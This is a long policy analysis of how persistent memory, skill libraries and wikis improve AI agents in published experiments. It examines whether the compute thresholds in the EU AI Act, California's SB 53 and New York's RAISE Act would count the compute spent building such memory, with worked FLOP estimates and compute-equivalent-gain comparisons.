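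Public evidence on how well these products work consists mostly of examples that the companies chose. At a conference in May, a product manager at Anthropic said that first-pass mistakes at the retailer Rakuten had fallen by 90% after it adopted memory, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the talk. If the figure is accurate, memory can have a very large effect on real work. But Anthropic had no reason to mention a customer whose agents stayed the same or got worse, so one success doesn't show the usual effect. Rakuten's staff may also have improved their instructions or changed models over the same period.

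A company could separate these causes by comparing runs of its own agent with and without memory. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in.

### Anthropic's tests of its own memory system

Anthropic published results from comparisons of this kind in *The components of agent memory* on 6 November 2026. The study counts only what lasts from one session to the next as memory, so it excludes the compaction that helped Astra.

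One of the tests used the product-database questions from Continual Learning Bench. Each question began a new session, and the agent received the correct solution after it answered. The only thing it could carry forward was a folder of notes. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives the average scores, and the last column follows from them:

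| Claude model | Without memory | With memory | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |

If all its answers were correct, Opus 5.5 would have needed about 5.2 queries per question without memory and 2.4 with it, at a fifteenth of a point per query. When Asawa and colleagues tested Claude Code on this database in the spring, it captured 43.6% of its headroom. The older Opus 5 gained the most from memory, and its score with memory was well above Opus 5.5's score without it.

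This is stronger evidence than a customer story because each model is compared with itself, with and without memory. But Anthropic chose the task, and Asawa and colleagues had already found that Claude learned more from the database than from most of their other sequences. The result confirms that current models can use notes well when the work has a stable structure and the feedback includes the right answer.

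The models also took different kinds of notes. According to A1.ro's *Anthropic dezvăluie că inteligența artificială Claude poate „visa”*, a Romanian news report, Sonnet 4.6 stopped at hypotheses and Opus 4.7 began to gather information into reference documents. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Opus 5's files held rules it had verified, earlier answers and warnings about traps.

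When told to record only their failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost much of their gain from memory, while Sonnet 4.6 was affected less. Anthropic thinks capable models do better when they decide for themselves what to write. Continual-ARC seems to contradict this, because its models saved little of use until the experimenters told them what to keep. But the instructions were very different. The Continual-ARC experimenters asked for a checked program that would solve the same puzzle again, whereas a rule to record only failures leaves out every working method. Together, the results suggest that bad instructions can reduce the gain from memory as much as good ones can increase it.

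### Pokémon with notes, and with corrected notes

The best-known comparison in Anthropic's study comes from Pokémon Red, in which a player collects badges by defeating the leaders of gyms. Two models received a folder in which they could write whatever they liked. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, and RBC-Ukraine's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* give their totals after about 10,000 steps:

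| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 3 |
| Characters written | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object or character. The notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time organising them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, and left out things it could read from the screen, such as its money.

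The models have different weights, so the three extra badges may not be due to short, selective notes. Fable 5 is much newer and might have won four badges without notes. As Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, Anthropic also describes only one run of each model, and chance can make a large difference in a long game.

Fable 5 may also have known the game already. The blogger qingze reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that when it played FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, it wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it. Its knowledge of published walkthroughs is in the weights, so comparing runs with and without notes cannot remove it.

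Anthropic's test with the card game Slay the Spire was better designed because it measured how much the same kind of file memory improved each of two models, which removes their starting ability from the comparison. Fable 5 improved three times as much as Opus 4.8, according to a company statement quoted by monkfrom.earth. But without the underlying scores, that ratio could describe gains of 3 points and 1 point or of 30 and 10. Hippo's gains on software and website tasks, by contrast, were about the same for strong and weak models.

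A second Pokémon experiment comes much closer to changing only the memory. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A building where players heal their Pokémon stands near the entrance, but Claude had wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side, so each time Claude left the building, it believed it had crossed the mountain. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

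Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new notes, Claude went straight back into the cave and arrived in Cerulean City just under 2,000 steps later.

Each version of the notes was run only once, and Claude might have succeeded with the original notes on another attempt. The causal explanation is still persuasive, because the false note accounts for the particular mistake Claude kept making. The comparison establishes that editing a file can decide whether an agent finishes a task. It doesn't establish how often that happens or that memory helped overall, since the false note had kept Claude stuck, and an agent with no notes might have looked at the map and walked into the cave.

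Outdated notes can cause similar trouble on a larger scale. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Dreaming may reduce this problem, but only if the session logs contain the evidence needed to correct the notes.

### A wiki written between tasks

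Dreaming can also create new material. In May 2026, Anthropic bought Stainless, a software company with about 350,000 internal documents, or roughly 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 turned the documents into a wiki of linked pages arranged by subject. Anthropic then asked 25 test questions and measured the share of marking criteria the answers met.

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
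|---|---|
| The wiki at an early stage | 13% |
| The finished wiki | 48% |
| Search of the documents | 53% |
| The finished wiki and search | 61% |

The rise from 13% to 48% mainly shows that a fuller wiki is better than a thin one. Even the finished wiki did slightly worse than ordinary search. For a company that already has a search engine, the relevant improvement is the eight points from adding the wiki, which is an uncertain estimate because the test had only 25 questions. In another test, on documents about company mergers, the model scored 87% with a knowledge base it had built and 73% with ordinary search, according to RBC-Ukraine.

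The benefit of the wiki seems to depend on the question. PyTorchKR reports that the wiki brought no clear advantage on a task where finding a single document was usually enough. A wiki should help more when an answer depends on connections between documents, because the agents have already found some of those connections.

The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but the agents had to read a great deal to write it. If they read the whole collection just once, the company would have to ask 21,000 questions before the savings matched the tokens used for reading. Anthropic accepts that dreaming is too expensive to repeat over every note, and recommends checking most often the notes that go out of date quickly or that agents use a lot. The few notes that load automatically at the start of every session need particular care, because an error in one of them affects every later task.

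## What the compute rules count, as written

The notes, skill libraries and wikis that improved agents in these experiments did not change the models' weights. Whether they add to the training compute counted under each law depends on how that law defines training and how broadly a few general phrases apply. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10²⁶ as its threshold for mandatory reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

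### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models and stricter duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The stricter duties are to test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they at least equal those of the most advanced models.

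Compute is a shortcut for finding such models. The European Commission's web page *Article 51*, with the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities unless the provider can show otherwise. The threshold applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for" the model's training.

On the plain meaning of those words, the agent that saved a note on Monday and used it on Tuesday adds nothing to the total, because it ran a trained model and stored some text. Article 51 does require the Commission to update the thresholds and benchmarks when technological change makes this necessary. Its examples of such change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and it doesn't mention memory or retrieval.

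### Which operations belong in the total

The phrase "used for its training" is hard to apply because companies run models for many purposes while they develop them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

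The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Parameters are weights, so under this definition building a memory adds no training compute, no matter who builds it or when.

A provider checking whether its model has systemic risk must use a wider definition, cumulative compute. The guidelines quote recital 111 of the Act's preamble, under which this includes compute spent on making the model more capable "prior to deployment". The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. The Commission adds a general rule that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

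Synthetic data generation is the most revealing of these examples because it is ordinary use of a model, in which someone prompts the model and collects its output. If a provider later trains a model on that output and it is not publicly accessible, the operations that generated it count, including those for any text the provider discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100.

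Whether an agent run counts toward training compute therefore depends on how the provider uses its output. Suppose a provider has an agent attempt a task eight times, as Hippo does, and compares the attempts to write a lesson. If the provider saves the lesson in a text file, the eight attempts probably don't count. If it instead trains the model's successor on the successful attempt, the compute for all eight counts toward the successor's total, along with the compute for the training itself.

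It is less clear how to count compute when a company trains on records of its customers' ordinary sessions. The model wrote much of that text, so it could qualify as private synthetic data. But the sessions served the customers and would have used the same compute if nobody had trained on them. The Commission does not discuss this case.

The guidelines also list computation that providers may leave out:

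- work that only tests a model, such as evaluations;
- research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans";
- the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns, a method called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

None of these exclusions fits an agent's memory well. A skill library contains lessons, but the agent learnt them, and no engineer had to understand them before the agent could benefit. The exclusion of human lessons probably doesn't show that the Commission meant to include machine lessons, because the list only gives examples and the Commission expects it to change as technology evolves.

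Applied to the kinds of system in the earlier sections, the wider definition gives these results:

| What happens | Does it add to the EU total? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's agent writes notes while it works | Almost certainly not | The model is already deployed and nobody trains it |
| A customer attaches a datastore to a finished model | Almost certainly not | The documents reach the model only as input |
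| A provider has its model build a skill library and releases the two together | Arguable | The work comes before deployment and improves results, but changes no weights |
| A provider trains a model to use a datastore, as DeepMind did with RETRO | Yes for the training, arguable for preparing the datastore | The training changes the weights |
| A provider generates agent runs and trains its model on the private records | Yes, for both the runs and the training | The runs are synthetic data |

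### The arguable case

The compute used to build a skill library that a provider releases with its model has the strongest case for being counted. A company might run a new model on 100,000 programming tasks before release, keep the procedures that worked, and load them whenever a customer asks for code. It would then have spent compute before deployment to improve what customers get. If it had trained the model on the same procedures, all of that compute would count.

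Several parts of the text, however, suggest that the rules don't count compute used to build external memory. Article 51 concerns computation used for a model's training, and the guidelines can't extend the Act beyond its words. The recital's three examples either change weights or produce the data for changing them. The formulas in the guidelines also focus on training. One is 6 × parameters × training tokens, and another multiplies the passes made *during training* by the operations in each pass. A provider following either formula would have no obvious place to enter the compute used to build a skill library.

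Much also depends on whether the improved capabilities belong to the model or to the AI system. The Act defines these separately, with a system containing a model and other parts, and it has separate rules for systems. If the library belongs to the system, it has not contributed to "the model's capabilities". Xu and colleagues drew a similar line between a model and its notes. A provider could reasonably leave the library out of the total, though a cautious one might mention it to the Commission.

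The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, market availability and use, and considers any further development by its provider part of the same lifecycle. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must track the model's compute for that whole period. "Prior to deployment" is thus not a strict cut-off, at least for a provider that keeps training a model after release.

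In Dreaming, Anthropic's service rewrites a customer's notes between sessions. This differs from the guidelines' examples of model development, though it could look like further development by the provider because the company that trained the model also runs the process that improves the agent. The examples are distillation, merging of weights and quantisation (storing the weights with less precision), all of which produce new weights. Dreaming produces new files for one customer and leaves every other customer's agent unchanged.

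### When someone else changes the model

Most agents with memory belong to companies that didn't train the model they use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it modifies the model in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

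This one-third rule is meant to identify significant changes to a model, but the usual test measures training compute. A memory might well significantly change what an agent can do. SAGE more than doubled GLM-5.2's rate of working kernels, and a company selling such an agent for chip programming would be selling something very different from the plain model. But the memory required no training of the language model, so the modification counts as zero under the usual test.

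Applying the one-third rule to an agent's memory would be a stretch, because the Commission's reasons for the rule fit fine-tuning and have little to do with an agent's notes. The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifications typically involve training on additional data, and the compute needed for that training grows with the size of the model. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to have used a significant amount of data, which is relevant to the provider's duties on copyright and documentation. However, the Commission calls the rule an "indicative criterion", which leaves some room to treat a company as a provider below that level, and the guidelines describe fine-tuning as only one way of modifying a model.

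If a company doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission uses 10²³ as its guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

The company that builds the agent may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. Those duties depend on what the system is for, not on a FLOP count.

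### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also decide to place a model in the stricter group regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models above it.

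Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for such a decision. Some concern size, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, and others concern the model's reach in the market. The most relevant here is point (e), which covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can access.

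This language describes a memory agent much better than a FLOP count does. An agent that keeps notes learns new tasks without further training, and a folder it can write to is a tool in the ordinary sense. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The Commission could therefore test a model with a memory attached and rely on the result, although Annex XIII does not mention memory by name.

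Designation applies to the model, however. Suppose a model below 10²⁵ FLOP turns out to be unusually good at writing and using notes. That ability comes partly from its weights, and every customer gets it, so designating the model makes sense. Now suppose the model is ordinary, but one company's agent has built up an exceptional memory store over two years of work. Designating the model would put duties on a provider that may never have seen the store, and would affect every other customer. The Act has no equivalent procedure for designating one agent's memory.

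Designation also depends on someone noticing that a model may qualify. When a model is going to cross the compute threshold, its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, often before training has finished. The Commission states that only the compute threshold and the rule on modified models currently trigger this duty. A provider below the threshold therefore doesn't have to tell the Commission that its model does far better with memory, even if officials would consider that a good reason to designate it.

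Memory might also come up when a provider above the threshold argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission strongly advises such providers to include anything that bears on capability, such as expected tool use and context length. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Adding long-term memory to a model assessed without it could be such a change.

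Once a model is in the stricter group, its FLOP count no longer affects its provider's obligations. The provider must assess systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, including its use. The wording of the counting rule therefore matters most for models that start below the threshold and improve afterwards.

### California's "other material modifications"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained and adaptable one, whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents. Those with large revenues must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

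The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The Legislature didn't define "material modifications". If the phrase covers any important change to what a product can do, a large skill library might qualify.

The bill's definition of an AI model gives this reading some support. It describes a model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An agent with a harness and a memory also fits that description, so a lawyer could argue that the whole agent is the model and that filling its memory modifies it.

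The better reading is probably narrower. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change weights. The phrase is also part of the rule for measuring the computing power with which a model "was trained", and the Legislature described training, in its definition of a model weight, as the process that adjusts weights.

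The definition of "deploy" suggests that combining a model with other software is not in itself a modification. To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and the last item would be unnecessary if modification already covered it. A harness with its external memory is most naturally other software, and a datastore is even less a part of the model.

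SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used broader wording. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its definition of "post-training modification" covered changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including giving it access to tools or data and combining it with other software. That definition would easily have covered memory, skill libraries and datastores. But it wasn't part of the bill's compute test either, which counted the computing used for training and fine-tuning. The broader wording suggests that California's lawmakers knew how to describe such changes, though wording from a different bill that never became law is weak evidence of what SB 53 means.

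It also matters who makes the change, because SB 53 counts modifications that "the developer" applies. When a customer's agent writes notes as it works, the developer has applied nothing, even on the broadest reading of "modification." As in Europe, a developer that fills a skill library before release would find it harder to argue that this doesn't count.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and it sets no FLOP count for the modification. The bill lets large developers decide what is substantial and only requires them to describe in their frameworks how they decide. A developer could treat the addition of long-term memory as substantial, but the text doesn't require it to. The rule would then apply when the developer releases the feature, not each time the agent learns something. It also applies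 only to models that have already passed 10²⁶ operations.

The Legislature acknowledged that the threshold might one day miss important risks. It wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions from 2025 are no longer a good guide to the law.

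New York's original definition covered models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law drops the cost condition and follows California's approach. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same 10²⁶ figure and the same words on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

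The arguments about SB 53 therefore also apply to New York's law. Writing to a memory or attaching a datastore probably doesn't change New York's compute count. A skill library that the developer builds before release arguably counts, but probably wouldn't be included. Courts in the two states could still interpret the same phrase differently, because neither has to follow the other. Dropping the cost condition makes no difference for a memory agent, because neither version included the cost of using a model after training.

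### What would happen if use counted

One response would be to change the definition to count the operations an agent performs while it learns. This would achieve little, as shown by a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The figures in this example are calculated from the usual estimates of compute for training and use, not measured.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
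|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One year of agent work, at one trillion tokens | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Distance from the trained model to the EU threshold | 10²⁵ − 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Use needed to cover that distance | 3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹¹ per token) | about 26 trillion tokens |

At 10,000 tokens per database question, a trillion tokens would cover 100 million questions in a year, or about 270,000 a day, but would raise the total by about 2%, to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate the agent would need 26 years to reach the European threshold and about 670 years to reach the one in California and New York.

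The increase would also be smaller than the error allowed in reporting. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are within 30% of the true figure, as far as the provider can judge. For this model, 30% is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 13 times the compute used for the whole year's work.

These figures include everything the agent does, and writing the memory may be a small part of that. If the 70-billion-parameter model read the 420 million tokens behind Anthropic's wiki once, it would use about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.001% of its training compute. Preparing a datastore can also take little compute. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, the size of the selector in *Memento-Skills*, could process 1.4 trillion tokens for about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.03% of the larger model's training compute.

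The improvement need not be as small as the increase in counted compute. A compute-equivalent gain of 1.6 would make the agent as capable as one whose model took slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If a year of experience produced that gain, the agent would reach the ability associated with the threshold while its compute count rose by 2%, even with all its use included. Nobody has established that memory produces such a gain across a broad range of tasks, so the example shows only that capability and counted compute can change almost independently.

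Updating the weights wouldn't necessarily make the learning show up under these rules either. Fine-tuning all 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of the agent's records would add 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original figure. Every law discussed here would count those operations, but they would barely move the total toward any threshold.

Under the one-third rule, how soon the agent's work would reach the threshold depends on whether the company can estimate the model's original training compute. A third of the example model's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the agent's work would reach after 15 years. But a company that couldn't make the estimate would use a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if the model had no systemic risk, and a year of work on a model this size would use about four times that much. In this case, only the definition's restriction to parameter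 updates keeps ordinary use from turning a customer into a provider.

If the total covered all of a popular model's customers, it might reach 26 trillion tokens in far less than 26 years. But the model would cross the threshold because of its popularity, even if every customer wiped the agent's memory after each task. One customer's notes also don't normally help another customer's agent.

A good memory can reduce computation, as Monday's note did for Tuesday's question and retained reasoning did for GPT-6 Astra. If regulators counted the operations an agent used each year to do a fixed amount of work, the total might fall as the agent improved.

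## Whether training compute still finds the right models

Even if regulators counted every operation an agent performs, they could infer almost nothing from the total about what the agent had learned. Defenders of compute thresholds can accept this, because they use the thresholds to choose which models to examine, not to measure ability. A threshold could still serve that purpose if memory mainly improves models that are already above it, but not if memory can make models below it as capable as those above.

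### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in detail for this limited use. They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because three imprecise relationships connect the two. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more ability, and more ability usually means more risk. They argue that regulators should therefore use compute only to pick out models for testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are easy to measure and show which platforms are worth examining, even though having many users doesn't make a platform harmful.

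Training compute has practical advantages as a way to identify which models to regulate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a duty to protect the weights from theft can apply during training. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will normally have a weaker model. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer may choose tests that hide what the model can do.

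Heim and Koessler knew that prompts, tools and other software could improve a finished model. They would account for this when setting the threshold rather than when counting training operations. A regulator would consider what complete products such as ChatGPT can do, and could then lower the threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for improvements not yet invented. Suppose models with today's software became dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would then be 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new kind of memory could make a model below it dangerous only by improving the model more than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

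They doubt that improvements of this kind will let a model "leapfrog" several generations of training, partly because some of the improvements work better with larger models. They made this forecast before most of the experiments on agent memory.

Some writers who are more critical of compute thresholds also want to keep them as a filter. Epoch AI, in a post written with Google DeepMind staff, describes many ways the training-compute figure has become less reliable, and cites Claude Code as software that makes a model far more capable without further training. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear in the models with the most training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, counts persistent memory among the reasons ability now depends more on how people deploy a model, but he too considers thresholds a useful first screen.

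How well this defence works depends on what the filter is meant to find. The EU's law targets models that match the most advanced ones, which is a relative standard. If memory raised every model's ability by the same amount, their ranking would not change and the filter would select the same models. But the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack is an absolute standard. The same uniform improvement could give that ability to some models below the compute threshold without changing their rank. Heim and Koessler's forecast mostly concerns relative ability, and they accept that a model's absolute ability may rise.

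### Models that change after release

The training-compute filter sorts models around the time of training. An agent fills its memory later, usually while run by a company that didn't train the model.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that a model that learns in use is hard to regulate because it keeps changing. If its abilities come to depend on what each user does with it, training compute becomes a less reliable guide to them, and there will be at least as many different models as users. Safety audits also become less reliable. An audit might find that a model gives little help with biological weapons, and a pharmaceutical company might then unintentionally increase that ability over months of ordinary work.

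Learning in use would also separate control over a model's abilities from the expertise to test them. Today the companies that create those abilities are also the ones best able to test them. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's use of it gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent may have had no way to notice the change, and the developer, which had the means to notice it, no longer controlled the model.

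Wilf-Townsend is mainly concerned with test-time training, in which a model's weights change as it is used. He doesn't claim that this will become common or dangerous, and says its effect may be as mild as "better memory or a longer context window".

Most of his argument still applies to agents with fixed weights, because it requires only that use lastingly changes what a system can do and that the change varies between users. Notes can have both effects. However, an agent's notes are separate from its model, so the developer's audit remains accurate for the model alone. Someone can also read the notes, delete them or copy them to another agent, so the change is easier to undo and to spread.

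Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024, as head of the research lab Cohere For AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on her essay, lists retrieval and tool use among the ways to improve a model without more training compute. It also notes that small models have beaten much larger ones, and gives the example of Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B is the newer model, so this is better evidence of progress in training than of gains after release. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the limited role thresholds have in existing rules.

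*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies a practical assumption behind the filter, that regulators can manage with a rough line because only a few companies can afford to cross it and officials already know who they are. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of ability that companies can reach just by enlarging pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. If further gains come from other methods, many more companies could build advanced systems, and officials would no longer know where to look. Caputo mainly has reasoning models in mind, but memory could have a similar effect, since a company can fill a skill library without owning a training cluster.

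### Converting a gain into training compute

To judge whether a tenfold safety margin is enough, a regulator would need to express the effect of memory as an amount of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain for comparisons of this kind. The calculation has four steps:

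1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score.
2. Add the improvement to a model trained with the same compute, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked for published cases in which a small model with an improvement had beaten a larger model without it, which gives a minimum for the gain. One case was a version of RETRO in which DeepMind added retrieval to models it had already trained. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval predicted the text better than a plain model with 7.5 billion. DeepMind had trained all the models on 420 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size:

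gain > (6 × 7.5 billion × 420 billion) / (6 × 172 million × 420 billion) ≈ 43

The result was very different on other texts.

| Text to predict | Model with retrieval | Larger plain model that it beat | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | 172 million parameters | 7.5 billion | about 43 |
| C4 (web pages) | 172 million | 1.5 billion | about 8 |
| C4 (web pages) | 425 million | 7.5 billion | about 17 |
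| Curation Corpus and LAMBADA | All sizes | None | Almost no improvement |

Retrieval probably helps most when the database holds text close to what the model has to predict. As in the earlier RETRO experiment, DeepMind trained the model's weights to use the database, using up to 3.3% of the original training compute.

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had a gain above 20. The estimated gain for agents was more than 10, because GPT-3.5 in an agent called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompts on a programming test. LATS explores several solutions and reflects on its failures, and it used about 80 times as much compute per problem as generating a single answer, so the gain can't be attributed to memory alone. These figures describe the models and methods of 2020 to 2023. They show that cheap additions could once make a large difference,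 but they don't provide a multiplier for current models.

### Why the conversion is unstable for memory

An improvement's compute-equivalent gain depends on how much it raises a score and on how much extra training compute would have raised it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, a better way of checking mathematical answers raised a score by 8 points, while 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the gain from the same improvement would have been 200^(8/10), or about 69.

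This is a serious problem for memory, because agents often store facts that a model could not have learned in training. No realistic amount of extra training would teach a model what one company's private column names mean, so a note about them could have an almost unlimited compute-equivalent gain yet be useless elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with agents that store memories, run code or browse the web. A plain model can't do many of these agents' tasks at all, so there is no baseline for comparison.

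The gain also changes with the contents of the memory store. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) tested its own memory system and ReasoningBank on new tasks after each had learned from increasing numbers of earlier tasks. Its own system's score kept rising, while ReasoningBank's rose and then fell, as it had in Hippo's long experiment. ReasoningBank's compute-equivalent gain would therefore depend on when an evaluator measured it.

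How well a kind of memory works also depends on the type of task. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested several kinds of memory on one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared them with simply retrieving the records of similar past tasks. Memories that condensed those records into strategies could do better than simple retrieval on web tasks, but several of them did worse on tasks that involved using software tools.

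Compute-equivalent gain works better for improvements to training than for improvements to agents. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without various design changes, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict the same text equally well. Agents have no common scale like this. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary forecast that used compute-equivalent gain, had to rely on an "average task" that it describes as poorly defined. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against a related measure, effective compute, partly because there is no agreed test to base it on.

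A regulator therefore can't use a single figure for the gain from memory to check whether a tenfold margin is large enough. Comparing that gain across models is more informative.

### Whether weak or strong models gain more

Memory will widen the gap between models above and below the training-compute threshold if strong models gain the most from it, but if weak models gain the most, it can substitute for some of the training they lack. In the builders' own experiments, Hippo helped all of its models by similar amounts and SAGE helped the strongest model most, while Anthropic reported a larger gain for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.

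*Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) also tested one memory system, ReMe, with several models on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of how well a model calls software functions. The last column is the normalised gain.

| Fixed model | Without memory | With ReMe | Gain in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.25% | 54.67% | 6.42 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.06% | 57.33% | 4.27 | 9% |
| o4-mini | 54.67% | 60.00% | 5.33 | 12% |
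| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 57.17% | 66.00% | 8.83 | 21% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.00% | 64.00% | 5.00 | 12% |
| GLM-4.7 | 68.00% | 73.83% | 5.83 | 18% |

The gain in points has no clear relation to the starting score. Two of the three strongest models gained the most as a share of the points still available to them, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

*REM* (2026) found that memory helped weaker coding agents and harmed stronger ones. Three models that solved at most 31.3% of the problems unaided gained 1.0 to 4.1 points from a document based on earlier work. Two models that solved more than 47% unaided did worse with every kind of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. An ideal version of the document produced the same pattern, so poor retrieval wasn't the cause. *REM* suggests that the notes distracted models that would have found the faulty code on their own.

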